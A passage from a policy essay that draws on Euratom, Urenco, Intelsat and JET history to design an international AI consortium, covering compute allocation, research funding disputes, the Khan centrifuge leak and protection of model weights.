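| How fast it ages | Hardly at all in storage | Within a few years, as newer chips do more work for the same electricity |
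| Whether it is scarce in 2026 | Utilities have large stocks, but Western enrichment would fall short without Russia | It depends on the buyer, the type of chip and access to power |

The biggest practical difference between uranium and chips is that chips age much faster. At the end of 2024, European utilities held almost 40,000 tonnes of uranium, enough on average to refuel their reactors more than three times. An agency that stored chips for an emergency would lose money every month and end up with obsolete equipment. It would do better to pay the owners of working data centres for the right to take over capacity at short notice.

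Chips are also harder to count than uranium. A tonne of natural uranium is much the same wherever it comes from, but chips of different generations differ greatly in performance, and their output also depends on how the owner connects them. An agency could convert them to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalents that researchers use, but it would have to revise the conversion as models and training methods changed.

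The scarcity of compute is harder to judge. Belfield described the most advanced chips as in short supply in 2024. A few technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a newcomer may face a shortage that Google does not. In some places, electricity may be a tighter limit than chips. Urenco's order book grew by 28% in the first half of 2026, partly because data centres need power. Euratom's rules for sharing out uranium were out of date almost as soon as its Agency began work, which suggests that founders shouldn't assume a shortage will last.

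### A compute agency with Euratom's three powers

A compute agency would first need a threshold below which orders are exempt. Euratom can exempt small quantities for research, and an AI treaty could similarly exempt orders under, say, 10,000 advanced chips. The threshold would have to cover rented chips as well as purchased ones. If the treaty copied Euratom's looser rule for services, the agency would have little control over developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

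The 1960 procedure is a better model for the contract power than the original treaty. Companies would negotiate their own prices and delivery dates and send the agency each large contract. For most orders, the agency's silence after a short deadline could count as consent. Orders large enough for frontier training should need its signature, because a busy office with 17 staff might miss one before the deadline.

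The right of option would apply to new capacity in data centres in the member states, whose owners would have to offer it to the agency before using it or renting it out. Euratom lets producers keep special fissile material for their own needs, and a similar exemption would let Google keep everything it built for its own models. The agency could instead have an option on a fixed share of all new capacity, such as a tenth, at the market price. Companies might respond by building outside the member states, so the option would work best if the members included most of the places with enough cheap power.

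Equal access would conflict with the consortium's own plans. If the consortium's training runs always came first, the agency would be little more than the consortium's purchasing department, and private developers in the member states would have good reason to complain. The treaty could reserve a stated amount for the consortium and have the agency divide the rest among other users.

If an agency divides a scarce supply in proportion to orders, as Euratom would, companies can get more by ordering more than they want. This matters more for AI because an AI developer can nearly always use more chips, whereas a reactor needs a predictable amount of fuel. Suppose companies want 900,000 chips and the agency has 600,000. A company that wants 100,000 would get about 67,000. If it ordered 150,000 while the others ordered only what they wanted, it would get about 95,000. The advance payments that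 Euratom's treaty allows would discourage this, provided that companies lost the money when they cancelled.

Euratom's Agency may not discriminate between lawful uses, and a compute agency should follow the same rule. An official who decided which models deserved chips could easily favour a national company. The agency could still refuse chips for an unlicensed training run, because members would have made such runs unlawful. That law would be a "legal obstacle" to supply, which Euratom's Agency lacks for Russian fuel.

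An equivalent of Chapter VIII of the Euratom Treaty would make the consortium the legal owner of the chips while companies kept the right to use them. The consortium could then block their resale or take them back from a company that broke the rules. Existing owners would expect compensation, and banks that had lent money against the chips would object. Euratom owns the plutonium that a reactor makes from its fuel, but owning the chips would not give the consortium the weights trained on them. A developer that lost its chips would keep those weights, so the treaty would need a separate rule for them.

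Belfield warns that controlling chips would be less useful if better algorithms reduced the number needed, or if developers could train a model across many scattered sites. A compute agency would then, like Euratom's agency in the 1960s, have powers designed for a shortage that had ended. It could start by collecting information on who has chips and who wants them, and use its stronger powers only when shortages or security required it. The treaty should still grant those powers from the start and let a majority of members activate them, because the members most dependent on a risky supplier are the least likely to agree once a crisis has begun.

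## Dividing research between the venture and its members

The Supply Agency was a small part of Euratom. In the 1960s Euratom put most of its effort into research, and its largest project was a reactor that it hoped European companies would build and sell. France and West Germany were developing their own reactors at the same time.

### Four laboratories and two budgets

The blockade of the Suez Canal in 1956 showed western Europe how much it depended on imported oil. Gerlini (2024) describes Euratom's Joint Research Centre as a key part of the plan to give Europe a new, independent source of energy. The Centre was to fill gaps in the members' nuclear knowledge, train specialists and build test reactors.

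According to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), Euratom's Commission chose to take over laboratories that members already had or were building rather than build a new centre. Ispra in northern Italy became the largest. Karlsruhe in West Germany worked on plutonium and similar elements, Geel in Belgium on precise nuclear measurements, and Petten in the Netherlands on testing materials. Talks about a French laboratory in Grenoble failed. Taking over existing sites saved money but was slow. In the Italian parliament, opponents accused the government of giving Ispra away, and Euratom did not get the site until July 1960.

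Euratom kept its accounts in units worth one US dollar. Its first programme, for 1958 to 1962, had a budget of $215 million, including $66 million for the Centre's laboratories, $60 million for prototype reactors and $46.6 million for outside contracts. Guzzetti gives $425 million for the second programme, which ran to 1967, though the directors of the reactor project remembered $415 million. The largest of the second programme's eighteen objectives were Ispra ($75 million), fast reactors ($73 million) and ORGEL, a new reactor design ($57 million).

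According to 1968 figures published by CVCE (1997), Euratom's six member states spent about $800 million a year of public money on civil nuclear research, a larger share of national income than the United States spent. Less than 12% of it went to Euratom's programmes. The six could afford a large common effort, but they put most of the money into uncoordinated national programmes.

### ORGEL and its test reactor

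Most power reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. American light-water reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel must be enriched. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. ORGEL, short for the French *organique–eau lourde*, used heavy water as the moderator and an oil-like organic liquid as the coolant. The liquid could get very hot without high pressure, and the designers hoped this would let them use cheap materials such as mild steel. With this design, Europe would not have needed American enrichment, although the Community would still have had to buy heavy water from America or build its own plants to make it.

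According to *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971), Euratom chose the ORGEL reactor after failing to unite its two largest members behind a single design. France was developing a heavy-water reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, and the German company Siemens was developing one cooled by heavy water. Neither country was working on ORGEL's design, so Euratom avoided competing directly with its members, but no member's industry depended on ORGEL's success. West German companies still objected, arguing that a publicly funded body had no right to develop power reactors.

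Leny and Orlowski, who ran the ORGEL project and so had reason to defend it, describe a conflict between its two purposes. It was supposed to produce a reactor quickly, but it also had to give the new laboratories at Ispra something to work on and pay for much of their equipment. One result was ECO, a small reactor for physics experiments, which the project did not strictly need. The builder promised to finish it in 22.5 months but took 40. By then France was building a similar reactor of its own.

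The project did need a way to test its fuel and the tubes that would hold it. Its engineers asked for test equipment in 1960, and 29 months later, in October 1962, the Commission decided to build a test reactor called ESSOR at Ispra. Deciding how to divide the contracts for the control system took another eight months. The Council's budget experts wanted Euratom to spend about a fifth of the programme's money each year, although a construction project needs most of its money soon after the decision to build.

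ESSOR's chain reaction began in March 1967, within 20 days of the date set in 1962. Shortages of staff and money then delayed full power until 19 June 1969. The Commission ended ORGEL that month. ESSOR had reached full power using a test circuit for Cirene, an Italian reactor design, and had not yet tested ORGEL's fuel in the organic liquid. The Italian government later took over ESSOR.

ESSOR cost $45 million, including design studies. Leny and Orlowski estimate that the whole project cost at most $150 million. They compare this with the cost of other reactor work, but warn that the figures cover different things.

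| Reactor work | Reported cost, in $ million |
|---|---|
| ORGEL, ten years | At most 150 |
| Dragon, an international high-temperature reactor in Britain, eleven years | 76 to more than 90, depending on exchange rates |
| Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor | About 300 |
| British fast reactors, to 1968 | About 200 |
| French fast reactors, to 1969 | Nearly 200, without the Phénix reactor |
| West German fast reactors, 1960–67 | About 75, without a demonstration reactor |

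ORGEL's total budget was not especially small. The project suffered more because money came late or its managers could not move it from one budget heading to another. Leny and Orlowski estimate that the project lost at least three years just overcoming resistance.

### Why no utility ordered one

In September 1964 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, visited Brussels and offered to cooperate on organic-cooled heavy-water reactors. The United States had just started its own project, and he acknowledged that Euratom's ORGEL was ahead. Euratom took five months to send a provisional reply, and its members then argued over the terms for 22 months. Guzzetti blames France, which did not want to hand European heavy-water technology to American competitors. The Americans cancelled their project in March 1967, partly because orders for light-water reactors had left them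 short of qualified staff.

Euratom had also been looking for a European customer. In October 1965 it presented ORGEL to companies and electricity producers at Ispra, but they had made their basic investment decisions years earlier. Euratom then invited companies to design a 250-megawatt prototype. Only one group responded, an expanded version of the consortium that had designed ESSOR. Its design, submitted at the end of 1968, had a reasonable construction cost for a prototype, but the electricity would have cost more than power from a large plant of a proven type. The fuel would remain expensive until there were enough reactors to justify a production line. The design also used slightly enriched uranium, which weakened the original argument for independence.

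A utility that ordered an ORGEL reactor would have paid more for a design that nobody had built at full size. Utilities wanted stronger guarantees for new reactor types than for proven ones. The Council had not promised to pay for a prototype, and the Commission decided not to ask for one.

Members chose different types of reactor. France had built gas-graphite reactors, which use natural uranium and so made it less dependent on the United States. West German industry adopted light-water reactors under American licences. Both countries were also developing fast reactors, which were meant to produce more fuel than they used. Euratom had contributed to this work under contracts of association, in which a national body ran the project and Euratom paid on average about 40% of the cost. The contracts let Euratom take part without requiring members to merge their programmes.

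### Fair return

Members without a large nuclear industry asked what they were getting for their contributions. Under the doctrine of fair return, or *juste retour*, each country expected Euratom to spend as much in its territory, through contracts or otherwise, as it contributed. Applied strictly to ESSOR, this would have meant dividing the project's spending among members in the proportions set by the Community's formula for research contributions.

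| Member | Share of research contributions (%) | Matching share of ESSOR's $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| France | 30 | $13.5 million |
| West Germany | 30 | $13.5 million |
| Italy | 23 | $10.4 million |
| Belgium | 9.9 | $4.5 million |
| Netherlands | 6.9 | $3.1 million |
| Luxembourg | 0.2 | $90,000 |

Leny and Orlowski report that by 1961 members wanted a fair return from each project as well as from Euratom's budget as a whole. Across the whole budget, Belgium could receive a measurement laboratory while Italy received a reactor. A fair return from each project is much harder to arrange, because the managers of a single reactor have to find suitable work for every member, even when the best firms are in two countries. In July 1962 Euratom introduced a contract-award procedure that the directors call enormously slow.

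Guzzetti is more sympathetic to the smaller members. They had joined Euratom to build a nuclear industry together, but France and West Germany now had national programmes and would benefit most from the research. The French replied that their lead predated Euratom and that the other members should expect to receive knowledge, while contracts went to the most experienced firms. Both positions were reasonable, although the knowledge was worth less to a country with no company able to use it.

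Intelsat's interim rule considered members' shares only when bids were comparable. Applied to ESSOR, it would probably have produced faster decisions and sent more work to France and West Germany. Intelsat's members put up with American firms winning most of the contracts, but their money bought them working telephone circuits. ORGEL's members could not yet use a reactor, so contracts were the most visible benefit they could show at home.

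### From five-year plans to monthly budgets

By 1964 rising costs had made the second programme's budget too small, and the Commission asked for another $50 million. The request led to a general quarrel at the Council's meeting in May 1965. France accused Euratom of spreading money over too many projects and laboratories to please members. West Germany wanted industry to take the lead. Italy and the Benelux countries wanted Euratom to help them build American-type reactors quickly. Guzzetti's account of this meeting relies mainly on Lawrence Scheinman's 1967 study, *Euratom: Nuclear Integration in Europe*, and a French doctoral thesis.

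The members agreed to add only $5.5 million, but they moved $34.8 million from other projects to Ispra, fast reactors and fusion, which gave Italy part of the return it wanted. Budget talks ran late, so Euratom began 1965, 1966 and 1967 on monthly instalments and could not start new projects.

When the second programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third. According to CVCE, ministers negotiated through the night of 20 December 1968 over the next year's budget. They settled on 120 million francs for work that all six would fund, and added optional programmes for members that wanted them. The Netherlands and West Germany, for example, kept the reactor at Petten running without the others.

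Annual programmes lasted until 1973, partly because members could neither agree on useful work for the Centre nor easily close it. Altiero Spinelli, the commissioner responsible for research, wrote in his diary that the French representative rejected the proposed programme in December 1971, then realised that France would still have to pay its share of wages and maintenance. Having no programme would cost France more than almost any programme would. Two weeks later, the Council renewed most of the previous year's work.

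### Rivals, presidents, reactors and managers

American competition best explains why ORGEL found no customers. Western Europe had 62% of the world's 11,200 megawatts of installed nuclear capacity at the end of 1968, according to Resources' *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*. But customers had turned to light-water reactors. By October 1969 the world had 82,000 megawatts of them in operation, under construction or on order. Even France gave up its gas-graphite reactors, despite years of experience with them and strong political reasons to keep building them. An editorial of November 1969, listed in CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, called the decision the end of the "war of nuclear reactor systems".

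There was still a market for heavy-water reactors. By 1969, Canada's CANDU reactors had about 6,000 megawatts in operation, under construction or decided on. Canada had concentrated almost entirely on heavy-water reactors, while Euratom was working on one design and its members on several others. National rivalry therefore helps explain why Europe had no equivalent of CANDU, although even CANDU's market was small compared with that of the American designs.

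President de Gaulle made cooperation harder. In 1961 he told Etienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's Commission, that France would not give Euratom information on national defence. He then replaced Hirsch with a loyal Gaullist, and the dispute led the Council to take all its important decisions unanimously. France opposed ORGEL, but West Germany increasingly did too, Belgium said it had no interest in heavy-water reactors, and Italy preferred Cirene. After de Gaulle resigned in April 1969, the members still needed almost four years to agree on a new multi-year programme.

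Weak management contributed to the delays, although much of the weakness came from Brussels. As early as December 1961, Le Monde reported that staff at Ispra were impatient with their limited autonomy (article kept by CVCE). Euratom paid well but had trouble recruiting, because researchers thought national laboratories offered safer careers. ESSOR started on time in 1967, which suggests that the engineers could keep to a schedule once they had a decision.

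A faster project might still have failed, because the design had problems. The engineers gave up their first choice of fuel in 1962 after tests showed it was likely to swell too much. They replaced the pressure-tube material in 1967–68 because it proved too weak. Better management would have given them time to solve these problems before light-water reactors took over the market, but it would not have guaranteed a cheaper reactor.

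### Fusion and JET

Fusion research went much better under the same treaty. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atoms, and in the 1960s nobody was close to building one, so there were no company products or national designs to protect. Guzzetti calls fusion the only field in which Euratom effectively coordinated all the main research centres from the start.

Euratom signed contracts of association with national laboratories rather than trying to move the work to Ispra. It did so after attempts in 1958 and 1959 to set up a joint study group with CERN, which Curli (2022) traces in the archives. By the end of 1962 it had agreements with five laboratories in France, Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands. Their directors met regularly to coordinate the work, and researchers could spend up to 18 months at another centre. The members renewed the contracts after a one-year interruption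 during the crisis of the late 1960s.

In 1968 Soviet scientists reported unusually good results from a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot gas in a magnetic field. European laboratories built their own tokamaks, then designed the Joint European Torus (JET), which was too large for any of them to build alone. Euratom was to pay 80% of the construction cost, the host country 10% and the associated laboratories 10%. Staff on loan to JET could return to their old jobs with their pensions and chances of promotion protected. However, unequal pay caused lasting resentment.

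The members still competed over the site for JET. The search began in 1974, and Ispra best met the technical criteria, but other countries distrusted it after its years of crisis. The finalists were Garching in West Germany and Culham in Britain. The decision took nine meetings at ministerial level or higher. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt accepted Culham in October 1977, partly in thanks for British help in freeing the hostages on a hijacked Lufthansa plane. The builders finished JET on time and within budget. Experiments began in 1983, and in 1991 JET produced about two megawatts of fusion power.

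JET differed from ORGEL in more than its lack of a product. It also gave national laboratories a machine they needed and could not afford separately, and it had experienced staff from the start. The argument over siting JET at Culham suggests that members still want local benefits even when they don't expect a project to lead to sales. But they could settle that question once, before construction, and then leave the managers to build the machine.

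### Would members starve a joint AI laboratory?

A joint laboratory for frontier AI would be closer to Euratom's ORGEL reactor project than to its JET fusion experiment, because it would build something that companies already sell. France would have to decide how to divide its support between the laboratory and Mistral. Other members might suspect that a French firm would profit most from research they had paid for. If the joint model competed with national ones, a member could stay in the venture but weaken it by delaying staff, approvals or the next year's funding.

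Abecassis and colleagues argue against relying on national champions, which they expect to duplicate expensive infrastructure and remain behind the frontier. The argument is sound for the members as a group. But nuclear research had similar economics, and France and West Germany still preferred to spend the money at home, where they controlled it and their companies gained experience.

Europe already shares some spending on computers. The EU supports AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and plans much larger gigafactories. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and France was due to get another large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. Having these machines does not in itself commit any government to a common model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the *Blueprint* on the OECD's AI site,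 leaves open whether Europe will use this capacity together or "in fragmented national silos".

The five planned gigafactories would have about half a million chips between them, a sixth of what Leicht thinks a serious attempt at the frontier requires. Spreading them over several countries would satisfy demands for a fair return, as Euratom's four laboratories did, but make it harder to use all the chips for one training run. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are studying ways for separate centres to train models together while each controls its own data and machines. This arrangement could resemble Euratom's fusion associations. If distributed training turns out slower or more expensive, members will get their local return but end up with a weaker model.

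Delay would also be more damaging than it was for ORGEL. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost $0.5 billion, less than a thirteenth of their figure for 2028. If a laboratory received a fixed budget to match the 2025 run and then lost three years to disputes, it would have less than a thirteenth of the money it needed. Annual budgets would also make recruitment difficult, because a researcher is unlikely to leave a secure job for a project that may have no money the next year.

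The demand for fair return may be easier to satisfy in AI, though. Every member could use the finished model, even one with no AI company, whereas Luxembourg could do little with the results of reactor research. Members would then get a service for their money, as Intelsat's members did, and might accept contracts awarded on price and quality. They would be less patient before the first model was ready, so the founders should commit the money for several years and agree on the sites in advance.

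Members would also be less likely to undermine the joint laboratory if their own laboratories depended on it. It could train only the large base models that no member could afford and leave members to adapt them, as Tan and colleagues propose. It could also borrow staff from national companies and guarantee them the right to return to their jobs. But a company such as Mistral already trains base models and would have to give up that work.

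## Keeping the shared technology from spreading

Staff who move between a joint laboratory and their national companies can take its secrets with them. Urenco's governments faced this risk with the centrifuge from 1970 and agreed on common secrecy rules, but Pakistan obtained the technology anyway. The governments later let plants in France and the United States use the centrifuges, but tried to keep the design from the companies that ran the plants.

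### The common secrecy rules

Under the Treaty of Almelo, each government's security agency protects centrifuge secrets at home, and the three agencies take turns acting for the group. The Treaty of Cardiff, which brought in France in 2005, sets out such rules in detail. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty Series No. 1 (2007)* (2007), includes these:

- Anyone who sees information graded confidential or higher needs clearance from a national agency and a reason to know it.
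- Citizens of other countries may not see such information unless all four governments agree.
- A government that receives a document may not lower its secrecy grade without the consent of the country it came from.
- Staff must register secret documents separately and account for them every year.
- Visitors to restricted areas need written accreditation, which their own country's agency sends in advance.
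- No centrifuge technology may leave the four countries without a unanimous decision by a committee of their governments.

Each country still enforces secrecy itself, and only the country where a leak happens can decide whether to prosecute. Each partner's secrets are therefore only as safe as they are in the least careful country, which in the 1970s was the Netherlands.

### A thief at a subcontractor

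Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had studied in Delft and Leuven, worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering consultancy in the VMF-Stork group, and never for Urenco itself. A document in the National Security Archive says that FDO was developing centrifuges on commission from the Dutch government and that Khan learned secret processes of the Almelo plant there. He then went back to Pakistan and ran a project to build a similar plant. Britain and West Germany had agreed to share secrets with the Dutch government, and had to rely on it to make a Dutch contractor follow the rules.

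Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan at FDO, warned the Dutch security service that Khan was spying. The authorities later arrested Veerman and questioned him for three days, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). The article also reports that Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said on Dutch radio in 2005 that the service already knew about Khan but the CIA had asked it not to intervene. Lubbers was speaking three decades after the events, and his account shifts some of the blame to Washington. If he was right, the warning reached the people responsible, but they had a reason to ignore it that they did not share with their Urenco partners.

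A working group of Dutch officials investigated the Khan affair in 1979. openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* explains that the government gave parliament an adapted version of the group's report in 1980 and published the original only in 2005. The officials had found that Khan obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design, but the 1980 version did not mention that design, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* lists the report's attachments, which include a letter of recommendation for Khan from his employer, FDO. They also include a summary of FDO's own deals with Pakistan, which gave the firm little reason to look closely at a Pakistani employee.

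The partners also learned of the theft late. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher neither confirmed nor disputed the four years. She replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing.

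Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal investigation of Khan in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have extradited him. They also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and another Dutch company. Khan was eventually acquitted because of a procedural error. In 2004 he admitted selling enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*).

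Urenco's governments mostly decided to apply their existing rules better. The Joint Committee concluded that security depended on "thorough and continued application" of the rules, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71* (1979). The committee strengthened monitoring and asked the three countries' security authorities for regular reports. That seems the right diagnosis, since the main failures were in supervising a contractor, acting on a warning and telling the partners. The Treaty of Cardiff addresses the last of these by requiring an agency that reasonably suspects a leak to promptly tell the other agencies and the committee.

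### Selling centrifuges without the drawings

Three later treaties extended the technology to new countries.

| Treaty | Who joined the three founders | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1992 | United States | A plant in the United States, run by a joint venture between Urenco and American companies |
| Cardiff, 2005 | France | Joint ownership of the centrifuge business by Urenco and the French company Areva |
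| Paris, 2011 | United States and France | Further American plants, owned by Urenco or Areva |

The Treaty of Washington allowed centrifuge technology into the United States for one joint venture, and only for peaceful purposes. The German law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the text in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). The venture first planned a plant in Louisiana but withdrew its application in 1998. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a plant in New Mexico in June 2006, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

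France needed centrifuges because Areva wanted to replace its old gaseous diffusion plant. Urenco moved its centrifuge work into the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva took half of the shares. ETC does the research and makes the machines, while Urenco and Areva run separate plants and compete for customers. Each company is entitled to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not favour one of its customers over another. If either company wants to do commercial centrifuge research, it must offer the project to ETC first. The governments also help ETC obtain any new centrifuge technology developed at the plants.

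Owning half of ETC gives Areva no right to see how a centrifuge works. The treaty requires the governments to ensure that shareholders do not get classified information "by reason of such shareholding". *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes the plants as in principle "black boxes" whose operators cannot see the technology inside. It also identifies a few grey areas. Regulators need some design information to judge whether a plant is safe, the people who assemble the centrifuges also need some, and a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary have received some.

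Under the Treaty of Paris, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty Series No. 31 (2012)* (2012), classified documents normally go first to the NRC, which must protect them at least as well as the Europeans do. The United States may not pass the technology to any country outside the treaty. These duties last as long as the technology remains in the United States, even if the treaty ends.

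American officials had the opposite worry, that a plant on their soil might produce secrets that would then flow to Europe. Under the treaty, the companies write a guide describing the data they expect from the plant, based on their plants elsewhere. Before the plant's data go abroad, an American citizen compares them with the guide and holds back anything outside the expected range. The NRC audits a sample later. An AI consortium with data centres in several countries would need a similar agreement, because records of how people use a model can help to improve it, and the host country might claim those records.

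Rules of this kind still depend on the people inside the plant following them. In 2019 the NRC cited Urenco's New Mexico plant for a violation after an employee of ETC's American arm deliberately took a classified component out of storage and put it in a colleague's lunchbox, and the component left the site. As at FDO, the employee worked for a contractor, but this time the regulator had authority over the plant and made the violation public.

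### The sale that did not happen

By 2013 all of Urenco's owners were willing to sell. The British government wanted to reduce its debt. RWE and E.ON, the German utilities, had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany was closing its nuclear power stations. The Dutch government had preferred to keep its share but agreed in May 2013 to sell, partly because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company. Urenco was worth about $15 billion by some estimates, according to Hibbs and Rengifo, and the press named possible buyers from Canada to Singapore.

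Under the Treaty of Almelo, the sale needed the agreement of all three governments. The Dutch used this power to set conditions. They wanted the governments to be able to approve each shareholder and the size of its stake, veto later sales, take away a shareholder's votes and dismiss directors who put security at risk. British and German officials and interested buyers objected that nobody would want shares on such terms.

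Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to help anyone obtain the technology, because the governments guarded it and shareholders had no access. Their argument is convincing for drawings. But they conceded that new owners might press the governments to relax their oversight, and they recommended a further agreement defining the governments' rights. The Dutch had good reason to want those rights settled before the sale, since a new owner that had already paid for its shares could resist conditions added later.

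No sale followed, and the same owners still hold Urenco in the same proportions. The Dutch conditions may have helped prevent a sale, but the Netherlands' partners could also have abandoned it for commercial reasons.

An AI consortium that plans to sell shares should write such conditions into its treaty before the first sale. Companies that invested in MacAskill's proposed AGI project would have no votes, but a large investor could still ask for technical briefings, and a rule like the one in the Treaty of Cardiff would let the project refuse.

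### Why Intelsat could share its data

Intelsat could give its members free access to technical data because the data alone was of limited use. In the early years, a western European country with satellite designs still needed an American rocket to launch a satellite. American firms lost little business by sharing what they knew, since they won most of Intelsat's contracts anyway. The worst likely result of sharing was a rival satellite system, which could reduce Intelsat's revenue but was far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon.

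Some of an AI consortium's knowledge is similarly safe to share. Members could exchange methods for testing models, reports of accidents and most findings about making models reliable. The consortium would have to protect its model weights, and the training methods that would help a rival train its own model, far more closely.

Stolen weights would be useful much sooner than stolen centrifuge drawings. Khan's project had to find parts and build a plant, and depended on foreign suppliers such as his business partner Henk Slebos, whom Dutch courts convicted of illegal exports. Each purchase gave officials a chance to intervene. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, far fewer than it took to train it.

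A thief could copy a model out of a data centre quickly. A trillion numerical weights, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing. Such a limit suits a site where a few researchers work on an unreleased model. A site that serves millions of people has to send out far more data, so a thief could hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

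Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, whereas a good centrifuge design can be useful for decades. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after it has fallen behind the frontier.

### Using the model without holding it

Members could send requests to the consortium's model and receive answers without getting its weights, much as Areva uses ETC's centrifuges without learning how to make them. Founders have three main options for where the model runs.

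| Where the model runs | What the member receives | Main risk to the weights | How the member could lose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium's data centres | Answers over a network | Theft from a small number of sites | The consortium or the host country cuts it off |
| Sealed computers in the member's country | Answers from machines at home | Someone opens or tampers with the computers | The consortium stops renewing permission to run it |
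| The member's own computers | The weights | The member copies them, or a thief robs the member | Very little could take it away |

Giving every member a copy of the weights would make theft much more likely. If each site had a 2% chance of losing its copy each year, and the risks were independent, nine sites would have about a 17% chance of at least one theft a year. A member that left the consortium would also still have the model. The treaty could require it to keep the weights secret, as the Treaty of Paris does with centrifuge technology, but the other members could not check that it had deleted every copy.

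Network access is safer for the consortium, but a user can still collect many of a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The consortium would therefore need to watch for unusually large or systematic use.

Members would also get a worse deal than Areva did. The centrifuges ETC installs in France can keep running during a dispute, but a model on distant servers can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. The consortium could partly offset this disadvantage by giving every member a treaty right to a stated amount of use and by keeping the model in data centres in several countries, so that no single government could cut off the other members.

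Sealed computers are a reasonable compromise for hospitals, electricity grids and other services that must not stop. Some AI chips can already decrypt a model inside a protected part of the hardware, which hides it from whoever operates the machine. But researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections, especially when they have physical access to the machine, and a member that hosts the computers would have plenty of time to try. The consortium should therefore send its less dangerous models abroad this way before it sends its best one.

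### Nine founders and one key

MacAskill proposes that each of his project's nine founders hold part of the encrypted weights, with six needed to decrypt them. The simplest way to do this would be to encrypt the weights with a single key, a very long secret number, and divide the key among the founders instead of the weights.

The designers can split a key among the founders with a standard method called secret sharing. If two founders had to agree, the designers would draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and give each founder a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders, the designers use a curve that takes six points to determine, and give out nine points. The real calculation uses special arithmetic so that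 five points reveal nothing about the key.

Under this arrangement, a thief would have to steal parts from six governments to unlock the stored weights, and the United States could not unlock them without five partners. The project could still recover the weights if three founders lost their parts or refused to cooperate.

The main weakness of encrypting the weights is that somebody has them before the founders encrypt them. Training changes the weights continually on thousands of chips, and the engineers who run it could copy them then. If the developer is an American company, the US government could also order it to hand over a copy. The other founders would have to inspect the training site, or keep their own security staff there, to have much confidence that the encrypted copy was the only one.

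Founders would also have to decide which actions require the key. If running the model requires it every day, any four founders can shut the model down for everyone, including members whose hospitals depend on it. Urenco's governments avoided this problem because their committee must agree before technology leaves their territory, but does not vote on the daily operation of plants. An AI consortium could similarly require six founders to agree before anyone moves the weights to a new site, gives a copy to a member or opens a model that the project had withheld as too dangerous. Approved data centres could keep running the models already in use, with a separate procedure for emergency shutdowns.

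The key would not protect against a security failure at a contractor, which is how Urenco's partners lost their technology. Many AI developers rent their data centres, so the owner's technicians work beside machines that hold the weights. Outside firms also test models and maintain equipment. The treaty should apply its security rules directly to these companies and let inspectors from any member visit them. An employee like Veerman should be able to report a suspicion to all the founders at once, so that no single government can decide to ignore it.

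Vetting staff by nationality would be a greater handicap for AI than it was for centrifuges. The *Blueprint*'s count of leading researchers suggests that much of the talent crosses borders, and a laboratory that admitted only members' citizens would turn away some of the best researchers. The Treaty of Cardiff lets the governments agree on exceptions. An AI consortium could use such exceptions widely for research while giving very few people, of any nationality, access to a complete copy of the weights.

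## Holding the venture to civil use

Secrecy rules keep a shared technology from outsiders, but they don't determine how members may use it. On 29 June 2026, after half a century of enriching uranium for civil use, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked for help to "re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes", meaning fuel for Britain's submarines.

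### Why British submarines use weapon-grade uranium

A submarine's reactor has to fit inside the hull, and replacing its fuel means cutting the hull open. Fuel with more uranium-235 allows a smaller core that lasts longer, and Britain designed its reactors for weapon-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that French submarines run on low-enriched uranium and that Russian ones probably use highly enriched uranium below weapon grade. Britain needs weapon-grade uranium because of its own reactor design, which it cannot easily change for submarines already in service.

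Britain stopped making military HEU at Capenhurst in 1962 and has since obtained it from the United States under a 1958 defence agreement. But the United States ended all HEU production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it. It fuels its navy from old stocks and has hired the company BWXT to build a pilot enrichment plant. The Panel links Britain's plan to doubts about future American supplies.

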